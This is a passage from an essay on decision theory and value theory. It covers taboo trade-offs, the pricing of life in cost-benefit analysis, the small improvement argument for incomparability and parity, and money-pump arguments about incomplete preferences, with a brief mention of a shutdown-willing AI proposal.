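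Raz goes further and denies that the indignant spouse ranks companionship above money at all. An economist can reply that she turns the money down, so she ranks "staying" above "leaving for a million dollars". Raz can answer that she refused to consider the question, which is different from considering it and preferring to stay. His argument also raises a problem of method. To put a number on a friendship, an economist has to ask what chance of losing it a person would accept in return for something else, and if Raz is right, a person who answers readily is already less of a friend.

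### Taboo trade-offs

People do react to such questions much as Raz describes. Fiske and Tetlock note in *Taboo Trade-offs* that asking people for the monetary worth of their children or friendships offends them as well as confusing them. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) then tested the stronger idea that people condemn even thinking about certain exchanges, which they summed up as "To compare is to destroy."

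In their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 as consistent libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine that American law forbade or restricted, including organs, votes, adoption rights and someone to serve your jail sentence. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The groups disagreed about which goods money should buy. The libertarians, of whom there were only twelve, were hardly bothered by either kind of purchase, while the Marxists disliked even some of the routine ones.

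The researchers also asked the students whether they would volunteer to fight a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before judging the purchases and half afterwards. Among both liberals and conservatives, those who answered afterwards were more willing (5.68 and 5.46) than those who answered before (4.35 and 4.48), as if they wanted to cleanse themselves of what they had just been thinking about. The researchers admit that the list may simply have made the proposal seem a more serious threat.

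Their second experiment separated what a person decides from how long he thinks about it. The 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or use it for other hospital needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would receive the only available liver. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought. The table shows the average outrage at Robert, on a scale from 1 to 7, whichever option he chose.

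| | Quick decision | Long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a child's life | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Thinking for a long time made Robert look better when he was choosing between two children and worse when he was choosing between a child and money. In the second case, it made him look worse even when he chose the child. Outrage was 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and about 3.4 when he saved him after much thought.

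If people had only wanted Robert to give life absolute priority over money, they would have been satisfied whenever Johnny got his transplant, but they also objected to the weighing. Perhaps they thought that weighing a child against money is wrong in itself, as Raz's view suggests, or they may have inferred that a man who finds this decision hard could decide differently next time. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either one gives a person a reason not to look too closely at her own trade-offs. Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can also make decisions easier, because people rule out trading them. In their two experiments, the difficulty of a decision and the negative emotions around it followed different patterns.

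All of this evidence concerns what people say about imaginary cases. Tetlock and colleagues note in a footnote that many economists would expect people's actual choices to contradict their claims that a value has infinite weight. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody redescribes it as routine or tragic. Johnny's case is easy to redescribe because better equipment and doctors would presumably save other patients, so Robert was also choosing between Johnny and other, unnamed children.

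### The price of a life

Governments often face choices like Robert's, and economists answer critics of pricing by pointing out that governments can't avoid them. Suppose a labor ministry is considering two safety rules that would each cost employers $20 million a year. A rule about machine guards would prevent one death a year, and a rule about scaffolding would prevent four. If the ministry adopts only the first, it makes employers spend $20 million to save a life in one industry but doesn't make them spend $5 million per life in another. Adopting only the second would save three more people for the same money.

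The ministry can prevent such mistakes by applying one cut-off to every rule, and that cut-off is a price on life even if nobody publishes it. Without one, the rules still put prices on life, but the prices differ between industries and nobody has chosen or defended them. This is the main argument for cost-benefit analysis, the method of adding up a policy's gains and losses in money.

The price is for a small reduction in each worker's risk, not for a particular person's life. If the scaffolding rule covers 400,000 workers, it costs $50 per worker and lowers each one's yearly risk of death by one in 100,000. The ministry is deciding how much to spend on that reduction, much as pedestrians decide whether $10 is worth the risk of crossing the street.

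This argument refutes the claim that governments do, or could, give life infinite weight, but it doesn't show that they price life in the full sense. Any decision that costs money and saves lives yields some ratio of dollars to deaths, and that ratio may reflect things besides the value of life. A ministry might reasonably spend more to protect children than to protect stuntmen who know the dangers and are well paid for them. The price also doesn't work in both directions, since a government that declines to spend $20 million to save one person may not accept $20 million to let someone kill him. Unlike a ranking of policies, a single dollar figure per death can't take account of who bears a risk and how a death comes about.

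The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that no monetary scale can precisely measure pristine beaches, love relationships or civil rights, so cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for them. Chang answered in 1997 that the method doesn't seem to need a precise unit. It does need costs and benefits to be comparable, since a trade-off between them makes no sense otherwise. In 2013, Chang put the other side more strongly, arguing that if no single unit measures all values, cost-benefit analysis can't value goods accurately. A ministry could accept both points by using dollar figures to help rank its policies, without treating the total as a measurement of everything at stake. Aristotle seems to have thought something similar. He denied that money could measure all value, but suggested that a conventional currency might do well enough for practical purposes.

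## Can two options be neither better, worse nor equal?

A ministry that can't price its policies can still rank them, but completeness requires every pair of options to be ranked, even if only as a tie. Suppose a young man is deciding whether to become an army officer or a priest. He knows a good deal about both careers, and neither seems better to him. If completeness holds, he must be indifferent between them, as he might be between two identical tins of soup, but a short argument suggests that he isn't.

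### The small improvement argument

Add $1,000 a year to the officer's salary. The young man would rather have the higher salary than the lower one, but the raise doesn't make him think that the army is better than the priesthood. So he accepts three claims:

1. The army career is neither better nor worse than the priesthood.
2. The army career with the raise is better than the army career without it.
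3. The army career with the raise is not better than the priesthood.

If the army career and the priesthood were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the raise would make the army career better than the priesthood. It doesn't, so the two careers aren't equally good. Since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

The same argument works for preferences. He prefers the army career with the raise (A+) to the army career without it (A), but he doesn't prefer either one to the priesthood (P), or P to A. By completeness, he is then indifferent between A and P (A ~ P). By transitivity, it follows that A+ ≻ P, which is false of him. His attitudes therefore violate transitivity if he is indifferent between A and P, and completeness if he isn't.

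Transitivity could be the assumption that fails if he doesn't notice small differences. Suppose the priesthood is worth as much to him as the army career plus $500 a year, but he only notices differences of more than $800. He will notice the $1,000 raise, yet neither army salary will seem better or worse to him than the priesthood. A second $1,000 raise would put the army $1,500 ahead, and he would notice that. If he is still undecided after two raises, as many people would be, completeness is more likely to be the assumption that fails.

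The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in June 2025, traces the argument to the 1950s. Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Raz later applied it to value, using the example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Philosophers have since explained such cases in four ways.

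### Perhaps we just can't tell which is better

According to the epistemic view, which Donald Regan has defended, either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and the young man doesn't know which. Careers differ in so many ways that they are hard to compare, and it is easy to mistake "I can't tell which is better" for "neither is better". Ignorance would also explain why the raise doesn't help. If he thinks either career could be ahead by the equivalent of $20,000 a year, an extra $1,000 is unlikely to change which one is ahead, and he still won't know which it is.

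Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. You taste a cup of strong, sharp coffee and a cup of soothing jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact you could be missing that would make one of the drinks taste better to you. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that you might have forgotten the taste of the coffee by the time you drink the tea, so Chang offers a choice between two dresses hanging side by side.

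An epistemicist could accept the drinks example but reject the careers one, where people have less authority over the answer. Chang replies with a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. It starts with a very badly paid army career that is clearly worse than the priesthood, and adds a dollar at a time to the salary until the army career is clearly better. If a single dollar can't take a career from worse to better, somewhere in between there is a career that is neither. That career can't be equal to the priesthood, because then 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better after all.

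Ignorance about which option is better also explains people's choices poorly. If two sealed boxes contain money and nothing suggests that either holds more, it makes sense to take the one with a $10 bill taped to it, even though you don't know which is worth more. If the two careers were like the boxes, the raise would settle the young man's choice even though he still didn't know which career was better. The epistemicist can answer that the young man has no definite odds to go on, but then the model keeps its ranking only by giving up definite probabilities.

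### Perhaps there is no fact about which is better

Chang's dollar-by-dollar argument resembles an ancient puzzle, the sorites. Adding one grain of sand never turns a collection of grains into a heap, so it seems no number of grains could make one. Most philosophers attribute the puzzle to the vagueness of the word "heap", which has no sharp boundary. James Griffin, John Broome and Luke Elson think "better" is vague in the same way.

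In Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), the vagueness often comes from the exchange rate between different respects. Baldness depends on both the number of hairs and their thickness, and nobody can say exactly how much thicker a man's hair must get to make up for losing fifty hairs. Suppose that, out of ten, the army scores 7 for comfort and 4 for a sense of vocation, while the priesthood scores 3 and 8. The raise lifts the army's comfort to 7.2. If comfort can reasonably count for anything from 40 to 60 per cent of a career's value, the totals at the two extremes are:

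| Weight on comfort | Army | Army with raise | Priesthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 5.20 | 5.28 | 6.00 |
| 60 per cent | 5.80 | 5.92 | 5.00 |

The raise improves the army career at every weight, but which career is better still depends on the weight. If no fact settles the weight, no fact settles which career is better. One of the three usual relations is true at each weight, so completeness still holds, but there is no answer to which relation it is. On this view, the young man is wrong to say outright that neither career is better.

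The best argument for the vagueness view is its simplicity. Everyone already accepts that words like "bald" are vague, and it would be surprising if "better" weren't. If vagueness explains the puzzle, we don't need to add a new relation to better, worse and equal, or to claim that no such relation holds between the two options.

Broome once hoped to show that vagueness is the only possible explanation. In 1997 he proposed the collapsing principle, which says that if Y is definitely not better than X, and it isn't false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Suppose army careers are ordered by salary, and a group in the middle are definitely neither better than the priesthood, nor worse, nor equal to it. Since "better" is vague, this group should have a blurred upper edge, where careers are definitely not worse than the priesthood but it is unsettled whether they are better. The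 principle implies that these careers are definitely better, so the edge isn't blurred after all. The group therefore either has perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe, or doesn't exist.

The principle has counterexamples. Elson recalls one from Erik Carlson, in which Alf and Beth are equal in everything that clearly matters in a philosopher, but Alf is the better speaker. It may be unsettled whether eloquence makes someone a better philosopher. Beth is definitely not better than Alf, so the principle implies that Alf is definitely better, even though that was supposed to be unsettled. Broome came to accept, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), that the principle isn't true in every case, though he thinks it may hold in common ones. Elson rejects the principle too, but still defends the vagueness view on grounds of economy.

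Chang's main objection, in another chapter of the same book, is that people can settle vague questions by decree, but not hard choices. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can agree to count him as bald, and nothing remains to find out. If the young man decides to call the army "better", he is no nearer to knowing how the careers compare. Some defenders of the vagueness view attribute this to anxiety about a momentous choice. Chang replies that a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings can't settle by decree which is more beautiful either, even though nothing is at stake.

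The objection works best if only the word "better" is vague. Elson suggests that the person's own preferences may be indeterminate. If so, redefining "better" would not settle the young man's question, which was how much he cares about comfort and vocation. But his question then looks less like one about the meaning of a word, and the comparison with baldness explains less.

### Perhaps the options can't be compared

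Raz accepts the young man's judgements and concludes that the careers can't be compared, since neither is better and they aren't equal. He uses the small improvement as his test. Two options are incomparable if neither is better and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one but not better than the other.

If "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only ways two options can compare, and none of them applies, then the options are incomparable. Incomparability also explains why the young man would still find his choice difficult with more information and, unlike vagueness, it doesn't require him to be mistaken about anything.

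Many economists of the 1930s thought that one person's well-being couldn't be weighed against another's. If they were right, some states of the world are incomparable. For example, a state in which your well-being is 10 and your neighbor's is 9 can't be ranked against one in which yours is 9 and your neighbor's is 10. But a state in which you both have 10 is better than either, because one of you gains and nobody loses.

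The difference between armies and churches doesn't seem enough to make careers in them incomparable. If it were, no army career could be compared with any priesthood, but a career spent guarding an empty warehouse for a corrupt general is plainly worse than a fulfilling life as a priest. So a defender of incomparability has to say that an army career can be compared with the priesthood when it is bad enough, and stops being comparable as it gets better.

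### Perhaps they are on a par

Chang thinks that the careers can be compared, and that philosophers have overlooked a fourth relation, parity, in which two options are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. Someone who recognized only "better" and "worse" would have to call two equally good cars incomparable, because he would be overlooking equality. Chang thinks that people who recognize only "better", "worse" and "equal" are making the same kind of mistake.

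Chang's main argument for this, the chaining argument, begins with Mozart and Michelangelo:

1. By the small improvement argument, neither man is more creative than the other, and they aren't equally creative.
2. Imagine a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, who is very bad. Each differs from the one before by a slight loss in a single respect.
3. Mozart can be compared with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative.
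4. When two things are very different in kind, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
5. So Mozart can also be compared with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, and with the next, and so on up to Michelangelo.
6. Mozart and Michelangelo are therefore comparable, yet none of the three usual relations holds between them. There must be a fourth.

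Step 5 relies only on repeated applications of step 4. It doesn't assume that if Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and Talentlessi with Michelangelo, then Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

Boot, Elson and Andersson have published objections to the argument, which is weakest at step 4. Anyone who believes that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, but that Mozart is better than Talentlessi, already believes that comparability with Mozart ends somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo. Step 4 rules this out, so it assumes the point in dispute.

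Chang's exception makes the problem worse. In the example of the two neighbors, the states in which they score 10 and 9, or 9 and 10, were incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second state to 10 makes the two comparable. A small change in one respect can therefore remove incomparability. Chang accepts this and limits step 4 to cases where people can balance the relevant respects against each other, as they might balance salary against pleasant surroundings. But someone who thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable will probably deny that music and sculpture balance in this way. Chang answers that no rule like the one for the neighbors makes the artists incomparable, and that we have to look at each case. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the argument persuasive mainly to people who already think the artists can be weighed against each other.

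Chang admits that the argument also has the form of a sorites. Perhaps a single step never seems to matter only because "comparable" is vague. Chang replies that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number reached this way is a natural number. To show that the chaining argument is one of these sound arguments, Chang relies on the point that hard choices can't be settled by decree, so the case for parity depends heavily on that point.

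Others have tried to capture parity without a fourth relation. Derek Parfit thought that a poet and a novelist competing for a prize might be only roughly equal, so that a slightly better poet need not beat the novelist. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that rough equality isn't a kind of equality and is better understood as parity. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines one option as better than another if you are rationally required to prefer it, and two as on a par if you may rationally prefer either. This matters for the thin version of the model, because the young man could then have a complete ranking of his own even though the careers are on a par. Chang disagrees, and thinks people can have a fourth attitude besides preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent.

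### What "better" means

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, argue that incomparability and parity are both impossible because of how comparative words work. They hold that if two things can both be assessed for some quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. This principle doesn't cover whether a song is hairier than the number five, because neither can be assessed for hairiness.

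Their evidence is a pattern of reasoning that everyone seems to accept:

- Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's. So Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's.
- Ann's holiday was no more relaxing than Ben's. So Ben's was at least as relaxing as hers.

If Taylor's and Kyle's papers were incomparable, "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" would be true and "Kyle's is better" would be false. Yet inferring the second sentence from the first sounds as safe as any inference in logic, and just as safe with a made-up adjective. Dorr and colleagues conclude that the inference is valid and that two papers therefore cannot be incomparable.

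People may hear "not as good as" as "worse than", but "not" doesn't generally work that way. Nobody infers from "my carburettor isn't part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor. Another possibility is that anyone who says "as good as" takes it for granted that the two things can be compared. A teacher who said "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A minus" would then be assuming that the papers are comparable, but Dorr and colleagues think the teacher assumes no such thing.

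They accept that the small improvement argument is valid, so they have to reject one of its premises. Like Broome and Elson, they treat the cases as borderline. This gives the vagueness view back the general argument it lost with the collapsing principle.

One reply is that facts about English can't settle facts about value. But the small improvement argument relies on the transitivity of "better", which Dorr and colleagues defend with the same sort of evidence. It sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert. Critics who accept this evidence for transitivity need a reason to reject similar evidence for comparability.

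Phrases that join two qualities look like exceptions to comparability. If a philosophy book is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues answer that the phrase combines two comparisons. A defender of incomparability might say the same about "better career", since Chang allows that goodness as a career may be only a list of what matters in a career. But a career can be better overall and still pay slightly less, so "better career" can't just mean "better on every item".

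Another of their arguments starts from the principle that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. It follows that two incomparable careers must either both be good or both not be good. If a chain of incomparable pairs led from an excellent career to a dreadful one, the dreadful one would have to be good. Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to the arguments that rest on this principle. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues draw further controversial conclusions from comparability and grant that opponents may treat these as more reasons to reject it.

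Even if they are right about "better", the young man may still lack a ranking of the two careers. If preferring a career is just wanting it more, the principle applies to his wants too, because "more" is a comparative. But if a preference is a considered judgement, as Hausman holds, he may never have made that judgement.

### What to do about the two careers

If the epistemic view is right, the young man should keep investigating as long as the answer is worth the effort. After that he has to rely on his best estimate, and he may choose wrongly without ever finding out. If the careers seem evenly matched, the raise is a good reason to join the army.

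If the question is vague, there is nothing more for him to discover. Broome thinks that whether he may choose the army is then also vague, and that the answer comes in degrees. The more the army pays, the more acceptable it is to choose it, so the raise counts in the army's favour without settling whether he may choose it.

If the careers are incomparable, whether the young man can justifiably choose either depends on what justifies a choice. Chang thinks a comparison must support a choice, so choosing either career would be unjustified. Raz thinks the young man has good reasons for each career, which justify choosing either, and that his will can settle which one he chooses. Sen's rule, that an option is acceptable if no alternative is better, also allows either.

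If the careers are on a par, Chang thinks the man choosing between them can create a reason for his choice rather than just discover the right answer. He can commit himself to the priesthood, for instance to its work with the poor, and that commitment gives him a new reason to be a priest. He can also drift into one of the careers, choosing it for the reasons he already had without committing himself to it. Flipping a coin suits equal options, but Chang thinks it misses the purpose of a hard choice, which is to let people decide what sort of life to lead.

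The views differ most when he chooses more than once. Suppose he turns down the army with the raise to become a priest, then leaves the priesthood a year later for the army at the original salary. On Broome's view he definitely made a mistake. At any given weight on comfort, either the better-paid army career was better than the priesthood, and he was wrong to turn it down, or it wasn't, and he was wrong to leave the priesthood for the army without the raise. There is normally no fact about which choice was the mistake. On Chang's view he may not have made a mistake, because people are entitled to change direction, even if they lose something by it. That seems right for a man who changes his mind after a year as a priest, but less convincing for someone who makes both choices in the same afternoon.

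## Is it irrational to leave some options unranked?

A person who leaves some options unranked may accept a series of swaps that leaves him with something he likes less than what he started with. Suppose a young man is offered an army career at a raised salary (A+). He prefers it to the same career at the original salary (A), but he doesn't rank the priesthood (P) against either. If someone proposes to swap A+ for P, he may accept, because he doesn't prefer A+ to P. If the same person then proposes to swap P for A, he may accept again, because he doesn't prefer P to A. He would then have the army career without the raise.

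Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that a person's preferences allow but that leaves the person worse off by their own ranking. Some conclude that reason requires completeness, and that the young man ought to rank the two careers.

### Pumps that force and pumps that don't

The usual defence of transitivity relies on the better-known money pump, the one against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a job candidate in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean charges her $20 for each swap until she is back at the post she started with.

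She can escape if she knows all the offers in advance and looks ahead, but the dean can defeat this too by changing the order. She holds the full professorship, and he makes three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate post.
3. Swap it for the assistant post.

She could keep the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. But she would accept the third, because she prefers the assistant post to the full one. If she refuses the second, she will therefore end up with the assistant post, and she prefers the associate one, so she would accept the second. If she refuses the first, she will end up with the associate post, and she prefers the full professorship even at a cost of $20. So she accepts the first offer and pays $20 for the post she already had.

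Her preferences require her to pay, whereas the young man's don't require him to make either trade. He could refuse P, or accept it and stay a priest. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing and accepts that it is a poor way to make money, since the exploiter may only have swapped one career for another.

A defender of completeness can therefore say only that nothing in the young man's preferences prevents a loss, not that leaving options unranked will cause one. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, are not theorems. They depend on assumptions about how a rational person acts over time, and according to the essay, the money-pump argument for completeness needs an assumption that is probably false.

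### Ways out of the pump

The young man could remember that he traded away A+ and refuse anything he ranks below it. He would then stay a priest and lose nothing. Gustafsson answers that by this time A+ is a sunk cost. The choice is now between A and P, and the fact that he could once have had A+ makes neither of them better or worse. This reply relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen.

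He could also make a plan at the start, such as "become a priest and stay one", and stick to it. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this reply. In some, he acts against his preferences, which seems irrational. In others, he changes his preferences to suit the plan, but if he has to do that to escape the pump, his original preferences still look faulty. In the mildest version, he only has to follow the plan unless he prefers to abandon it. That is enough to stop the pump, because he never prefers A to P. Gustafsson objects that he doesn't prefer P to A either, so it is hard to see why abandoning the plan would be irrational.

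Chang's account of commitment suggests an answer. If committing himself to the priesthood gives him a new reason to be a priest, he may prefer P to A by the time the second offer arrives. But he is then no longer undecided, so this answer doesn't defend people who stay undecided.

Or he could deny that he has made any mistake. Neither trade was irrational, so perhaps the pair of trades wasn't either. Gustafsson argues against this in four steps:

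1. It is irrational to end up with A, knowing all the offers in advance, when you could have kept A+ for nothing.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational. A person can only carry out a sequence by making the choices in it.
3. Swapping P for A wasn't irrational, because A+ was no longer available and he doesn't prefer P to A.
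4. So swapping A+ for P was irrational. It would have been irrational even if he had stayed a priest, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what happens afterwards.

So he should refuse P if he knows that he will later be offered A. More generally, he should not give up an option when doing so can't lead to anything he prefers and might lead to something worse. This precaution protects him from the simple pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build another pump that he can't escape.

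### A pump for the cautious

Suppose the young man holds the army career. He prefers to pay as little as possible, but no small fee makes him rank the army against the priesthood. An exploiter makes four offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one:

1. Pay $10 and keep the army career.
2. Pay $20 and keep the army career.
3. Swap it for the priesthood.
4. Swap it for the priesthood and pay $10.

If he refuses all four, he keeps the army career for nothing. As before, the reasoning runs backwards:

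- At the fourth offer, he has no preference between the army for free and the priesthood less $10, so he might end up with either.
- At the third, refusing can't lead to anything he prefers to the priesthood, and might lead to the priesthood less $10. Precaution tells him to accept.
- At the second, he is therefore choosing between the army less $20 and the priesthood. He might end up with either.
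- At the first, refusing can't lead to anything he prefers to the army less $10, and might lead to the army less $20. Precaution tells him to pay the $10.

So he pays to keep a career he could have kept for free, and this time each step follows from a rule.

The natural reply is that he can refuse four times and so never choose an option over one he prefers. Refusing is dangerous only because he might later do something foolish, and it is up to him whether he does. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain how he would break a tie, and answers that the argument for precaution does not depend on what the person expects to do. The reply works only if it is irrational for him to depart from his usual way of breaking ties, and separability rules that out.

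The dispute therefore depends on separability, which is easier to accept for people who rank everything. If someone has a preference at every point, letting the past decide would mean acting against that preference. This is why honoring a sunk cost is usually a mistake, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. But a man who thinks "I gave up the raise to be a priest, so I won't go back for less" gives up nothing he prefers. He uses the past only to settle what his preferences leave open, and Gustafsson hasn't shown that this is irrational.

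Gustafsson lists six assumptions for the argument against cycles and ten for the one against unranked options. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles. This also matters for transitivity, because Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the money pump for transitivity fails if people may leave options unranked.

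### Many utility functions instead of one

If the young man may leave careers unranked, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem no longer gives him a utility function. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how much of the theorem still holds without completeness. Gustafsson reports one of Aumann's examples, in which you compare a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea. You prefer the cocoa if the lottery will probably give you coffee, and the lottery if it will probably give you tea. But you may leave the two unranked over a range of probabilities, rather than switch at an exact one.

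Aumann proved that such preferences still have at least one utility function that assigns a higher expected utility to whichever option you prefer. But a higher expected utility no longer implies that you prefer the option. Suppose an economist gives the young man a function that puts the priesthood slightly above the army. The function is consistent with all his preferences, but it also ranks two options that he leaves unranked.

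A single utility function compares every pair of options, so theorists represent a person who leaves some options unranked by the set of all utility functions that fit their preferences. The person prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher, and leaves the two unranked when the functions disagree. If the person's preferences are complete, the functions agree on every comparison and the set reduces to a single function. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses a 2017 theorem by Richard Bradley that represents a person by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a utility function.

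The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the functions to the members of a committee. When they disagree, the committee needs a rule for choosing, and theorists have proposed two main ones:

- Choose any option that is best according to at least one member. Isaac Levi proposed this rule in 1974.
- Choose any option to which no other is preferred, that is, any option that the members don't all rank below the same alternative. Aumann suggested this rule.

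Suppose one member ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, and another ranks them C, B, A. Levi's rule allows A and C. Aumann's rule allows B as well, because neither A nor C beats B in both rankings.

As a compromise, the young man might have a third option of becoming an army chaplain. It might score 4.9 for comfort and 5.9 for a sense of vocation, while the other two careers keep their earlier scores. The table gives the totals across the same range of weights on comfort.

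| Weight on comfort | Army | Chaplaincy | Priesthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 50 per cent | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 60 per cent | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The chaplaincy isn't best at any weight, so Levi's rule excludes it. Aumann's rule allows it, because it beats the army at a weight of 40 per cent and the priesthood at 60. The argument for Levi's rule is that, whatever weight he settles on, he could do better than the chaplaincy. The argument for Aumann's is that there is no particular career he prefers to it.

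Adding a coin toss between the army and the priesthood to his options can settle this dispute. If the scores are utilities, the toss has an expected utility of 5.6, 5.5 or 5.4 at the three weights, always 0.1 more than the chaplaincy. He therefore prefers the toss to the chaplaincy, although he prefers neither the army nor the priesthood to the chaplaincy. Aumann's rule then excludes the chaplaincy too.

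Both rules let him choose sensibly between careers he hasn't ranked. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens argue more generally in *Small amendment arguments* (2025) that judgments like his about the raise may be a problem for rational choice only if the ranking behind them is complete.

Neither rule stops the money pump if he applies it to one trade at a time. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a rule for whole plans. At each point, he considers the plans that are still open and acceptable, and follows any that wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He may keep the raise or become a priest, but once he has given up A+ he may not accept A. The essay proves that people who choose this way don't end up with less than another available plan would have given them. They never have to act against a preference, because the rule only breaks ties. Gustafsson would reject the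 rule because it lets the past matter, but it shows that unranked options don't by themselves lead to losses.

One proposal for AI systems that are willing to shut down relies on unranked options, so the essay examines whether someone who follows the rule would gradually come to act as if everything were ranked. Its example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it could equally have set off toward the other.

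### Filling in the gaps

Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, take the middle position that you needn't rank every option, but it should be possible to complete your ranking without breaking any other requirement of reason, especially transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this coherent extendibility. Many of these theorists think rationality governs only the judgments people make and doesn't oblige them to make any.

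The young man passes this test because he ranks A+ above A and could place the priesthood above both, below both or between them. By the small improvement argument, he would fail it if he were indifferent between the priesthood and each army career. So people who say that the raise makes no difference are inconsistent if they are indifferent, but not if they are undecided.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's general condition for completing a ranking. A ranking can be completed if and only if no series of steps, each to an option you rank equal or lower, leads to an option you prefer to the one you started with. Cyclic preferences fail this test, so requiring that a ranking can be completed rules out the professor's circle but allows the young man's indecision.

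Completeness may also demand less than it seems to. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if you were to compare them. A calculator doesn't store the answer to every sum, but it can work out any sum you enter. On this account, people can satisfy completeness without having thought about every pair of options, but they violate it if they compare two options and still have no ranking, as the young man does.

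### Two boxes and a dollar

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare raised a puzzle about unranked options that doesn't involve a series of trades. In a version adapted to the young man, a fair coin toss has determined which of two closed boxes contains the army contract and which contains the priesthood. Someone adds a dollar to the right-hand box. Should the young man take that box?

It seems obvious that he should prefer the right-hand box, since both boxes give him an even chance of each career and the right-hand one also gives him a dollar. Yet however the coin had landed, if he looked inside he would see the army in one box and the priesthood in the other, and a dollar isn't enough to make him prefer either. If he already knows that he won't prefer the right-hand box once he has all the facts, why should he prefer it now?

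At any weight on comfort, the right-hand box has the higher expected utility by the value of the dollar, so both Levi's rule and Aumann's require the young man to take it. Hare also describes a rule he calls deferentialism, which lets the weight depend on how the coin landed. If the left-hand box holds the army, he may give comfort a weight of 60 per cent, so that the army scores 5.8 and the priesthood 5.0. If it holds the priesthood, he may give comfort a weight of 40 per cent, so that the priesthood scores 6.0 and the army 5.2. The left-hand box scores higher in both cases, so he may take it and leave the dollar.

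Francis and Gustafsson argue that he should take it. They deny that people may always adopt now the attitude they know they will have later. Suppose you can choose between a prize that comes with a bonus if a coin lands heads and the same prize with the bonus if it lands tails. You know you will prefer one of them once the coin has landed, but you should be indifferent now.

Their positive argument is based on his reasons for valuing each career. In their version, the careers are law, which pays better, and poetry, which is more fulfilling. The two boxes are equally good for fulfillment, because each has an even chance of containing poetry. The box with the dollar is better for money, so nothing he cares about favors the other box.

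It is tempting to say instead that he should compare the boxes case by case and ignore any case in which the contents are unranked. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. Take three gambles, each of which depends on which of three equally likely events occurs:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | P | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | P |
| Gamble 3 | P | A | A+ |

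In event 1, gamble 1 gives him a result he prefers to the one from gamble 2, and in the other two events the results are unranked. So he should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, he should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, even though each gamble gives him a one-in-three chance of A+, of A and of P. These circular preferences would make him as easy to exploit as the professor.

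The case for taking the dollar is strong, and it doesn't depend on completeness. People who leave options unranked can still have firm preferences about their chances of getting each one.

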